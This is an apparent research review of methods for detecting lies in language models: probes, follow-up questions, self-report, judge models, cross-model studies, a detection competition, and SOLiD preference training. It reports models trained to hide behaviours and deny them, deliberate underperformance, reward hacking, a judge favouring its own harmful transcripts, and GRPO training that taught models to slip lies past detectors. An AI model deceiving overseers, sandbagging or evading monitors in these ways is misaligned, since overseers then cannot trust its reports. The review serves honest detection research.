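Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also told GPT-4o to drop its role and asked whether its earlier answer had been honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

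Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples by similar comparisons and then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of them. One reason was that a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it. Counting every change towards the opinion as a lie therefore mislabels some random changes as lies.

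More careful labelling can't fix every problem, because comparing answers across contexts assumes that the model's belief stays the same. To test this, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, though strong counterevidence could change its answer. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its claim sincere. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Comparing answers would label both cases as lies, but Gemini was probably sincere in the first and may have been role-playing in the second.

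One of MASK's six categories has no neutral answer to compare. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the benchmark doesn't test whether the model believes the facts in this category, because the prompt supplies them. The secret service scenario comes from this category, and its label depends on assuming that Gemini believed the story.

Another approach is to set a task that depends on a belief without asking about the belief. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for a French translation of a sentence in which the user goes to a bakery. In French, a woman writes "je suis allée" and a man writes "je suis allé". One of the models chose the feminine form, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

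On such unfamiliar tasks, the female and male versions of the model acted on the belief they had been given 60% of the time on average, or 78% with a newer base model. Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks allow an answer that avoids gender. An older model organism trained to believe the user was female still assumed a male user 23% of the time, which suggests the training had not fully instilled the belief.

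Wang and colleagues relied on similar evidence. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow encoded instructions while denying any knowledge of them. The model also followed encoded instructions it had not seen in training, so it could evidently read the code. Cooney and colleagues remain cautious about such models, because a model can learn which outputs go with which inputs without representing the secret as something it knows.

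### Plans, reflexes and a circular test

Smith and colleagues' main objection concerns strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare it with simpler kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without knowing what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player chooses it for what it will make an opponent think, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards.

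One way to tell a habit from a plan is to change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers can run similar tests on language models by varying the prompt, but the results are often ambiguous. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model that decided on them. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been planning to get around the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of criticising those applicants, and the summaries could be identical in either case.

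A lie detector would be most valuable for catching strategic deception. Developers can deal with many habitual falsehoods in other ways, such as by measuring flattery and training the model to do less of it, but a model that deceives strategically may behave well whenever someone is measuring. However, a detector that catches every habitual falsehood may still miss all strategic deception, because the two may not have the same internal cause.

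Smith and colleagues consider it promising to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. This approach still depends on what the model believes, so reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs cause the same problems. Researchers who study animals can usually assume motives such as hunger and infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and a chatbot that only talks provides no actions to compare with its words. Agents are easier to study in this respect because their actions can contradict what they say.

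To test a lie detector, researchers need statements that they know to be lies. To know that a statement is a lie, they have to show that the model believed the opposite, which is what the detector is supposed to establish. A test collection can therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose.

Cooney and colleagues try to work within this limit. They surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own, which acknowledge the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. Researchers can label the lies from the reasoning and test detectors that read only the answers or the activations. This works only for lies that appear in the reasoning, and it gives an unfair advantage to any detector that also reads the reasoning. Such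 labels will be harder to get from models like Astra, which write out less of their reasoning.

Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can currently confirm it. How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will add useful clues to an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. The weak hope is close to triage. A detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general is useful there even if it isn't detecting lies, and researchers can test it without proving what the model believed. The strong hope is a form of assurance, which requires the evidence that is currently missing.

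### What a detector needs

The main kinds of lie detector differ in their inputs and in what is needed to build them. Some use a model's activations, which are available to the model's developer, or to anyone if the weights are public. An outsider who can only send messages to the model has to use another kind.

| Detector | What it reads | Access to internals | Labelled lies for training |
|---|---|---|---|
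| Linear probe on the statement | Activations while the model makes the statement | Needed | Needed |
| Unrelated questions | Answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions | Not needed, but output probabilities help | Needed |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | Activations at the model's yes or no | Needed | Needed |
| Self-report | The yes or no itself | Not needed | Not needed |
| Second model as judge | The transcript | Not needed | Not needed |

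Even when a method needs no labelled lies for training, researchers need some to measure its accuracy, so the objection from Smith and colleagues applies to every method in the table.

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns the activations at one layer of the network into a score. It usually uses logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the vector of activations for one token, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The rest of the formula converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1, which the operator reads as the probability of a lie.

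Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and b = −1.5. If a token produces h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), then w·h = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.6. Adding b gives 1.1, so p is about 0.75. A token with h = (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) gives w·h = 0.6 and a total of −0.9, so p is about 0.29. Training adjusts w and b until known lies get high scores and honest statements get low ones. The value of p may not be a realistic probability on other kinds of text.

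The best-known example is the deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, often called the Apollo probe after Apollo Research. Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt it, explain that its training data combine factual statements with system prompts that call for either honesty or deception. The method cuts the last five words off each statement and trains the probe on the activations of the last five tokens that remain. The probe then averages its scores for all the tokens in a new answer and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary answers.

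The published code had an error in this last step. It set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across answers, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, without changing the probe's weights, the true positive rate fell from the reported 96% or more to 73.2%.

Probes also fail when they learn the wrong signal. The Apollo probe's training examples differ in whether the prompt calls for deception, so the probe might learn to recognise a deceptive role instead of a false statement. A linear probe also misses any information that a weighted sum of activations can't pick out.

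It is also uncertain whether strategic deception leaves a consistent signal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that it probably does. A model can learn to deny something by reflex, but keeping up a false story across many situations probably requires it to represent both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues are less sure, because a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause. For example, a chess program may make the same type of attack so often that opponents learn to expect it, although no part of the program represents that attack and each instance comes from a search for good moves. They don't claim that language models work this way. The FAR.AI argument seems stronger for long, elaborate deceptions than for a single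 false answer.

### Questions after the statement

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at how a model behaves after a suspected lie, rather than at its internals. They prepared 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspect statement. Some were about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Others were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the rest were ambiguous or meaningless.

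The operator asks one question after the statement, records the answer, and removes both from the conversation before asking the next question. A logistic regression then takes the 48 answers as input in place of h. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected 1,280 lies that they had instructed GPT-3.5 to tell and 1,280 truthful answers. They trained the classifier on 70% of these examples and tested it on the rest. A more sensitive version uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of its answers.

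The method can work even when a model mostly sticks to its lies. *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, by one of the paper's authors, reports that when asked whether their previous statement was accurate, the lying model said yes 73% of the time and the honest one 95%. A yes is only 1.3 times as likely from the honest model, though the author calls it strong evidence of honesty. A no is more informative, since it is over five times as likely from the lying model. The classifier combines many such clues.

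The detector seems to pick up a tendency to keep lying. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the detector still gave a low score. It can therefore raise a false alarm about a model that is ready to lie but hasn't yet done so, and miss a lie from a model that will be truthful from then on. Missing a lie is the more serious failure for oversight, because a capable model might lie about a single matter and answer everything else normally.

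Cooney and colleagues ask the model a single, more direct question, whether it lied in its last message, and apply a probe to its activations when it replies. To build the training data, they instruct a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They ask it which country a famous city is in, keep only the cases where it knows the answer, and then ask whether it lied. They discard cases where the model answered honestly but said it had lied, and train the probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no".

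The models that stand by their lies matter most in this design because they answer "no", just as the honest models do, so the probe has to distinguish a false "no" from a true one. It can't do this if the model has no information about why it answered as it did, as in the example with the star. The probe also did worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to behave the same way, which suggests that fine-tuning can alter the signal.

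### Self-report and outside judges

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it lied and trust its answer. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues tried this, but the method works better with newer models. Wang and colleagues found that asking a model to classify its own statements was hard to improve on, even for lies it had been fine-tuned to tell. But they had not trained these models to defend their lies in every setting, and a model with that training might admit fewer of them.

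Hopkins and colleagues found that asking a model to judge a transcript of the conversation as an outside observer worked better than asking it "Did you lie?", for models of every size. A model playing a role may stay in character when addressed directly, and describing the conversation from outside may avoid that. Judging a transcript also doesn't require the model to examine the causes of its own answer.

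The observer can also be a different model. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the subject model's reasoning and answer, but removed the system prompt because it might contain an instruction to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. A judge that knows the right answer can spot a false statement, but it also needs evidence that the subject model knew the statement was false. If the transcript contains no such evidence, the judge can only guess whether the model lied or made a mistake.

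The FAR.AI team built model organisms to show other ways a judge can fail. One model assessed transcripts accurately in nearly every case, but it always approved its own transcripts when they contained help with biological weapons, even though nothing in them identified the author. Another wrote code that worked only for the test it had been given and argued that this was acceptable. A weaker judge accepted the argument even after the researchers had warned the judge about this kind of cheating. Because the team built these failures deliberately, they don't show how common such failures are. The team uses them as part of its case for probes, since a small classifier has no goals that another model could appeal to and does not respond to arguments.

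## Lie detection across model sizes and kinds of lie

How well a lie detector works depends on the subject model, the kind of lie, and whether the lie comes from a prompt or from training. Studies from 2025 and 2026 varied all three. Detectors were better at catching prompted lies when the subject model was more capable, but most failed on lies that researchers had trained into a model.

### Lies told on instruction

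Cooney and colleagues made the widest comparison across model sizes, covering 31 open-weight models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tested four detectors: the Apollo probe, a probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" (the follow-up probe), a classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions, and a judge that reads the subject model's reasoning and answer.

Each model took trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt and answered them again, once under a prompt that encouraged honesty and once under a prompt that encouraged lying. The 64 lying prompts included direct orders, role-play and various kinds of pressure, and half told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. For every detector except the judge, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

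All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that accuracy always rises with capability. There were many exceptions. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set, was 0.84, the same as its median across all the models. It reached 0.95 on the considerably less capable Gemma 4 31B.

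The judge was usually the most accurate detector, scoring above 0.9 on most models. But it scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which write out their reasoning before they answer. It scored 0.87 on Qwen3-8B, which does write out its reasoning but ranks slightly below Llama on the index. Much of the judge's improvement with capability may therefore come from being able to read newer models' reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also did not ask any model to hide its lies from the judge, so their trend might not continue with models like Astra, which write less and control their reasoning better.

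The probes' improvement needs another explanation. Cooney and colleagues suggest that models represent internally whether they are being honest, and that this information becomes easier to read in more capable models. In earlier research, however, Kumar (2026) found that probes trained in the standard way did worse on larger models in the Gemma 3 family (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*). When he added training examples in more writing styles, the average AUROC on new styles rose to about 0.98 for both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models. He concludes that the decline came from narrow training data, not from model size.

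More varied training data doesn't always help, though. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a wider set of examples, its median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models and fell considerably on others.

### Lies trained into a model

A model's hidden goal may come from training rather than a prompt, so Cooney and colleagues tested the same detectors on their 13 model organisms, which they had trained to show a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. The organisms were versions of two closely related 27-billion-parameter models. Some invented academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English.

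The researchers asked each model directly about its hidden behaviour. They mixed in similar questions about behaviours the model did not have, such as asking a model that hid the user's gender whether it knew the user's hair colour. The median results for the three detectors that don't read reasoning were much worse on these questions than on prompted lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
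|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would catch about 71% of lies. A detector at 0.65 would catch 31%, and one at 0.52 would catch 5%. At 0.50, the detector would flag 1% of lies and 1% of honest answers.

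The AUROC figures are better. The Apollo probe scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer 75% of the time, even though few of the lies scored above the threshold. An operator with labelled examples of the relevant kind of lie could choose a better threshold, but an auditor searching for an unknown goal has no such examples.

The two tests differed in the kind of lie as well as in whether the models had been trained to lie. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 on this model and the unrelated questions scored 0.51, so both failed on this kind of lie even without training to lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning does seem to explain its lower score on the trained versions.

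The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test favoured it. The researchers had used the written reasoning to confirm the lies, so they had excluded any lie that the reasoning did not reveal.

An earlier experiment suggests that written reasoning adds less when researchers haven't selected examples in this way. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave a judge the reasoning of three test models as well as their answers. Adding the reasoning raised the judge's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84 for a model that secretly followed encoded instructions, from 0.64 to 0.66 for one that did badly at mathematics unless it received a password, and from 0.95 to 0.96 for one under pressure to lie. The two studies used different models and judges, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to expect an AUROC of 0.82 from a judge in a real audit.

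### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The failure on prompted gender secrets suggests that a detector may learn to recognise particular kinds of lie instead of lying in general. To test this, Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including factual lies, deliberate underperformance, flattery and false accounts of a model's own reasoning.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. Each model was trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on both halves. On the kinds seen in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the unseen kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the original model with a suitable prompt. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not improve performance on the rest.

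The detectors' training carried over mainly between similar kinds of lie. Training a detector on one kind of false claim of inability helped it recognise models that deliberately chose bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Some of the errors may be due to wrong labels. GPT-5 had changed about a quarter of the labels when reviewing them, including 46% of those in a category about models favouring their own earlier statements. Before relying on GPT-5, the researchers compared its verdicts with a human annotator's on about ten examples in most categories. The AUROC of 0.95 shows that the fine-tuned models predicted these labels well, but some of the labels are probably wrong.

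Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor results on new lies, though they did not test them directly. A model may have no information about what caused its answer, in which case training can't teach it to report the cause. Some of the lies may be reflexes, so a detector trained on flattery learns only to recognise agreement with the user. The model's beliefs may also change with the context, in which case some of the "lies" would be sincere and the detector would learn to detect a change of context.

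All three explanations would let a detector succeed on familiar examples without learning to recognise lying. The first best fits false accounts of reasoning, but it explains less well why detection fails to carry over from factual lies, where the model can state the true answer when nobody pressures it. The third better explains the failure on role-play.

Probes have the same difficulty. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard probes had close to chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. A judge that read the transcripts did best overall.

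In the hardest dataset, models denied knowing the answers to dangerous questions, although they had given the right answers elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B's answers, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe on a different layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

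A good ranking on this dataset can also be misleading, because a probe could achieve it just by recognising the wording of replies. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer". They built a detector from two sets of questions, one that the model could answer and one that nobody could, and followed every question with the same denial. They used the difference in average activations between the two sets to measure whether the model knew the answer. This measure separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. Across the wider benchmark, they also tested six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers. The highest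 share of lies that any detector caught on any model was 47%.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no single probe design that works for every kind of lie. Some lies were easier to detect in early layers and others in later ones, and more complex probes did not consistently outperform logistic regression.

The benchmark's labels also have problems. In another of its datasets, models chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions after the user stated a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck the answers marked correct in Llama's examples, and among the examples labelled as lies it disagreed with 34% of them. The checker could be wrong, but manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate in the source of the questions. Llama's statements about itself are also unreliable. When the researchers asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours it did not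 have, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were false confessions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

### Judging from the transcript

Some language models can detect lies by reading a transcript, without training on labelled lies. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B achieved an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were close to chance.

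Qwen3-235B's result may be near-perfect partly because it interprets transcripts in a similar way to GPT-5, which produced the final labels. Qwen3-235B was also judging its own lies, so the result doesn't show that it would catch lies by a more capable model.

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues tested lie detectors on a harder task, using five settings with Anthropic's Claude models. Two settings used an ordinary model, and three used models they had fine-tuned to conceal something. The detectors could not use labelled examples from these settings, because a developer looking for an unknown lie would have none. Asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated examples of honesty and giving it a special prompt raised the average to 0.88.

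Honesty training raised the share of questions that the models answered honestly from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt raised it further to 65%.

Probes did poorly in early tests on two of the five settings, and the team did not pursue them further, so the comparison is less informative about probes than about prompts. In one setting, though, the team's best detector identified wrong answers perfectly by using a feature inside the model that responded to correct multiple-choice answers. So a model's internals can be very useful to someone who knows what kind of lie to look for.

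On ordinary requests, most of the prompted detectors flagged about 5% of answers. Some of those answers contained real mistakes, so not every flag was a false positive. At that rate, a million answers would still produce 50,000 flags, so a developer could review only a sample of them.

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a competition held in July 2026 with $50,000 in prizes, tested many approaches to lie detection on the same data. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, reports that the suspect models came from three families and had between 27 billion and 120 billion parameters. Some were instructed to lie, and others had additional training that changed how they lied. In one track, detectors could question the suspect model and use a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a trusted judge. In the other, they could also read the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

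EleutherAI's judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, leaving out any hedging or personality, and finally decided whether the reply was deceptive. Its AUROC averaged 0.926 on the two validation datasets, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised this only to 0.945. The team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with scores of about 0.95 and 0.97.

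These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work elsewhere, because teams could submit new versions every 30 minutes and use the results to improve them. One dataset was also very easy, with the organisers' own simple judge averaging 0.96 on it but only 0.56 on the other. Cadenza Labs based the final ranking on datasets the teams had not seen. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of the track with internal access used the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript. Their own detector would have come 16th out of 30.

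After the competition, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a wide range of other datasets. Every probe did well on some, but ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one.

A small judge could catch lies by much larger models, which is encouraging. But many of the lies were plainly false, such as a claim that Somalia is "a delicious type of pasta", so the judge could succeed mainly by checking facts.

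EleutherAI also found a less obvious shortcut, in which judges seem to use their own knowledge to guess what the tested model knows. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it got wrong every time, then paired all 120 with the same reply, "I don't know the answer." Because the replies were identical, they contained no information about which were lies, but three judges still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether one of the judges could answer the question itself predicted lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

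This works because language models learn from much of the same text. It would not reveal whether a model had a private goal, and would be less useful against a model that knew much more than the judge. EleutherAI adds that the competition did not cover deception by omission, such as an agent leaving things out of its report on a long task.

### Why detection both improves and fails

| Study | Lies tested | Better results | Worse results |
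|---|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, as described by Al Zami and colleagues | Seven datasets from four models | A judge did best overall | Standard probes were near chance on most datasets |
| Wang and colleagues | Five settings with Claude models | AUROC 0.88 for a model with honesty training and a special prompt | Probes did poorly in two settings |
| Cooney and colleagues | Prompted lies from 31 models and trained lies from 13 | Balanced accuracy 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies without reading reasoning | Balanced accuracy 0.50–0.65 on trained lies without reading reasoning |
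| Aletheia's Quest, as described by EleutherAI | Lies from three model families | AUROC of about 0.97 for the leading team on validation data | AUROC 0.56 for the simple judge on the harder dataset |
| Hopkins and colleagues | 12 settings and eight model families | AUROC 0.98–0.99 for a large prompted model | AUROC 0.70–0.75 for fine-tuned models on new kinds of lie |

The figures in this table can't be used to rank the methods, because the lies and the measures differ. For example, the Apollo probe's results on trained lies look poor as balanced accuracy (0.52) but much better as AUROC (0.75).

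The improvement with capability and the failure on trained lies can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Cooney and colleagues found the improvement by comparing subject models on the same kind of lie, and the failure by comparing kinds of lie in subject models of the same size. Their results don't show whether trained lies also become easier to detect in more capable models, because both of the models they trained to lie had 27 billion parameters.

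The trend on prompted lies is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a future model with a hidden goal. That model would be more capable, which might make its lies easier to detect, but it would also tell an unfamiliar kind of lie for reasons that arose in training. In the experiments so far, those last two changes hurt detection much more than going from an average model to a highly capable one helped it.

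It also matters whether the subject model or the detector is becoming more capable. Cooney and colleagues used the same judge for every subject model, so their trend comes from lies becoming easier to catch, not from a better judge. Hopkins and colleagues had models judge their own lies, so the liar and the detector became more capable together. A developer who must use a weaker, trusted model to supervise its strongest one can't rely on either result, though EleutherAI's results with a small judge are somewhat encouraging for lies about common knowledge.

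### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors are far from supporting confident claims about what an uncooperative model believes, but could plausibly provide useful evidence for an audit.

Fulfilling the strong hope would be very valuable. A model that pursued a harmful plan over many conversations would probably have to keep its goal in mind throughout. Developers would learn more from evidence of such a goal than from a single harmful action, which might be a one-off mistake.

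Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the developer uses a detector with a false positive rate of 1%. For a negative result to lower that chance to 5%, the detector needs a true positive rate of at least 79%. If the initial chance is 50%, the required rate is about 95%. With the follow-up probe's estimated true positive rate of 31% on trained lies, a negative result would lower a 20% chance only to about 15%.

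Some detectors might meet the lower bar on prompted lies. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the comparison, the best detector that did not read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, equivalent to a true positive rate of about 83% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues still consider this too low for the strong hope. A larger problem is that this figure comes from lies the model was asked to tell, while the calculation depends on the true positive rate for lies the model has its own reasons to tell.

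They propose estimating that rate with a contest in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to catch them. They did not train any model to evade the detectors in their own study. Such a contest might still underestimate how hard detection is if the first team had far less computing power than a company training its most capable model. A model that recognised the test could also lie clumsily during it and more carefully afterwards.

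The weak hope is less demanding, and researchers can test it by checking whether a detector helps them find hidden behaviours they planted. Audits would need other tools even with a perfect lie detector, because a model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and could then honestly deny having it.

Some evidence supports the weak hope. Wang and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. The model sometimes confessed in detail after honesty training and with a suitable prompt, and an auditor could check these confessions. But the researchers got similar results without the extra training by asking the same question four times with an honesty prompt, so a more elaborate method has to do better than this simpler one.

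None of these studies compared auditors who had a lie detector with auditors who did not, so the weak hope remains plausible but unproven. That comparison would also help developers choose between detectors. A judge may add nothing to what auditors could learn from reading the transcript, so a less accurate probe might be more useful if it catches lies that leave no sign in the text.

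## Lie detectors in place of human labellers during training

Developers can also use a lie detector while training a model, to help decide which answers to reward. The model may then become honest because its lies keep getting caught, or it may learn to tell lies that the detector misses. FAR.AI has published two papers on when each happens, using a method called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD).

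### Why a fooled labeller rewards lies

RLHF usually relies on preference learning, in which a labeller compares two answers to the same request and picks the one they think is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, including the mistaken ones.

If a model fails to repair a program, it can admit the failure or claim success. A labeller who doesn't run the program will probably prefer the claim of success, and training will make such claims more common. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy describes this as an incentive built into naive RLHF, which reinforces tricking the user when that is easier than solving the task.

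Experts could prevent this by checking every answer, but a training run may need labels for tens of thousands of answers. SOLiD uses a lie detector to decide which answers the experts check.

### How SOLiD works

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested the method on DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples generated with other language models. Each example contains some facts, a question, an honest answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one says the recommendations have been working normally.

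The procedure has five steps:

1. Experts label a small set of answers as honest or deceptive, and the developer trains a linear probe on the model's activations for those answers. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples for this.
2. The probe scores every answer in the rest of the data.
3. Answers that score above a threshold go to an expert, who recognises the lies. The others go to a cheaper labeller, who tends to prefer a convincing lie to the truth.
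4. The developer trains a reward model on the resulting preferences.
5. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The probe plays no part in this step.

Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with a simple rule. An honest answer is worth 1 point, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, and a lie that it flags is worth −1. If two answers are worth R₁ and R₂ points, the chance that the labeller picks the first is

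exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

An unflagged lie therefore beats the honest answer 73% of the time, and a flagged lie beats it about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the second figure, but their formula yields 12%.)

Lying can still pay under this scheme. If a model lied without knowing which lies the probe would catch, each lie would earn on average

2 × (1 − TPR) − TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR.

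Lying earns less on average than the 1 point for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model that can tell which lies will pass earns 2 points for each of them, however high the detector's true positive rate is. A missed lie does more harm in SOLiD than in ordinary triage, because the cheap labeller reads it and rewards it.

Lie detectors are attractive because they save expert time. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and the developer trains a rough detector on 300 of them, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Experts need to label about 3,000 answers to find those 300 lies, and another 15,000 to review the detector's flags. If they instead spent all 18,000 labels on random checks, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and the model would gain about 1.5 points per lie on average. With the detector, they catch 80%, and the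 model loses an average of 0.4 points per lie. The advantage disappears if lies are very common, because random checks then find plenty of them, or if the model learns to fool the detector.

### When training produced honesty and when it produced evasion

Cundy and Gleave trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average. GRPO is on-policy because the model learns from text it has written itself. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns directly from the labelled pairs in the dataset. DPO is off-policy here because other models wrote the text.

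GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. These are the results for one model before training and three models after it:

| Training | Detector's TPR | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models switched abruptly from honesty to deception when the detector's TPR was below about 70%. Below that threshold, they lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. At a TPR of 57%, the average-reward formula gives about 0.3 points for a lie told at random, well below the reward for honesty, so the model must have found kinds of lie that the detector tended to miss.

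DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic true positive rates. A GRPO model tries several answers and learns which ones the reward model scores highly, while a DPO model trains on only one fixed pair per question, so it has little chance to find answers that get past the detector. The DPO model's rate of lying roughly tracked how often the labellers preferred lies. Off-policy training such as DPO is safer here because it is worse at finding high-reward answers, which gives developers who want the most capable model a reason to choose the riskier method.

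A second safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The reference was a copy of Llama that had only learned to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset. GRPO maximises

R − β × D,

where R is the reward, D is the KL divergence (a measure of how differently the two models would answer) and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, weak penalties led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, and strong ones brought deception down towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong penalties are practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models now tend to use weak ones.

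A high TPR probably helps partly because it leaves the reward model few undetected deceptive answers to learn from. The preference data contained 58,500 deceptive answers. A detector with a TPR of 70% misses about 17,550 of them, enough to learn a pattern from, while one with a TPR of 99% misses only about 585. This effect could weaken as reward models improve. When Cundy and Gleave gave a reward model the exact point values, to imitate a more powerful one, training generally produced more deception at the same TPR.

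Many of the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold but well above ordinary honest answers. A developer could have caught them by lowering the threshold after training and accepting more false alarms.

### Larger models lie less after training

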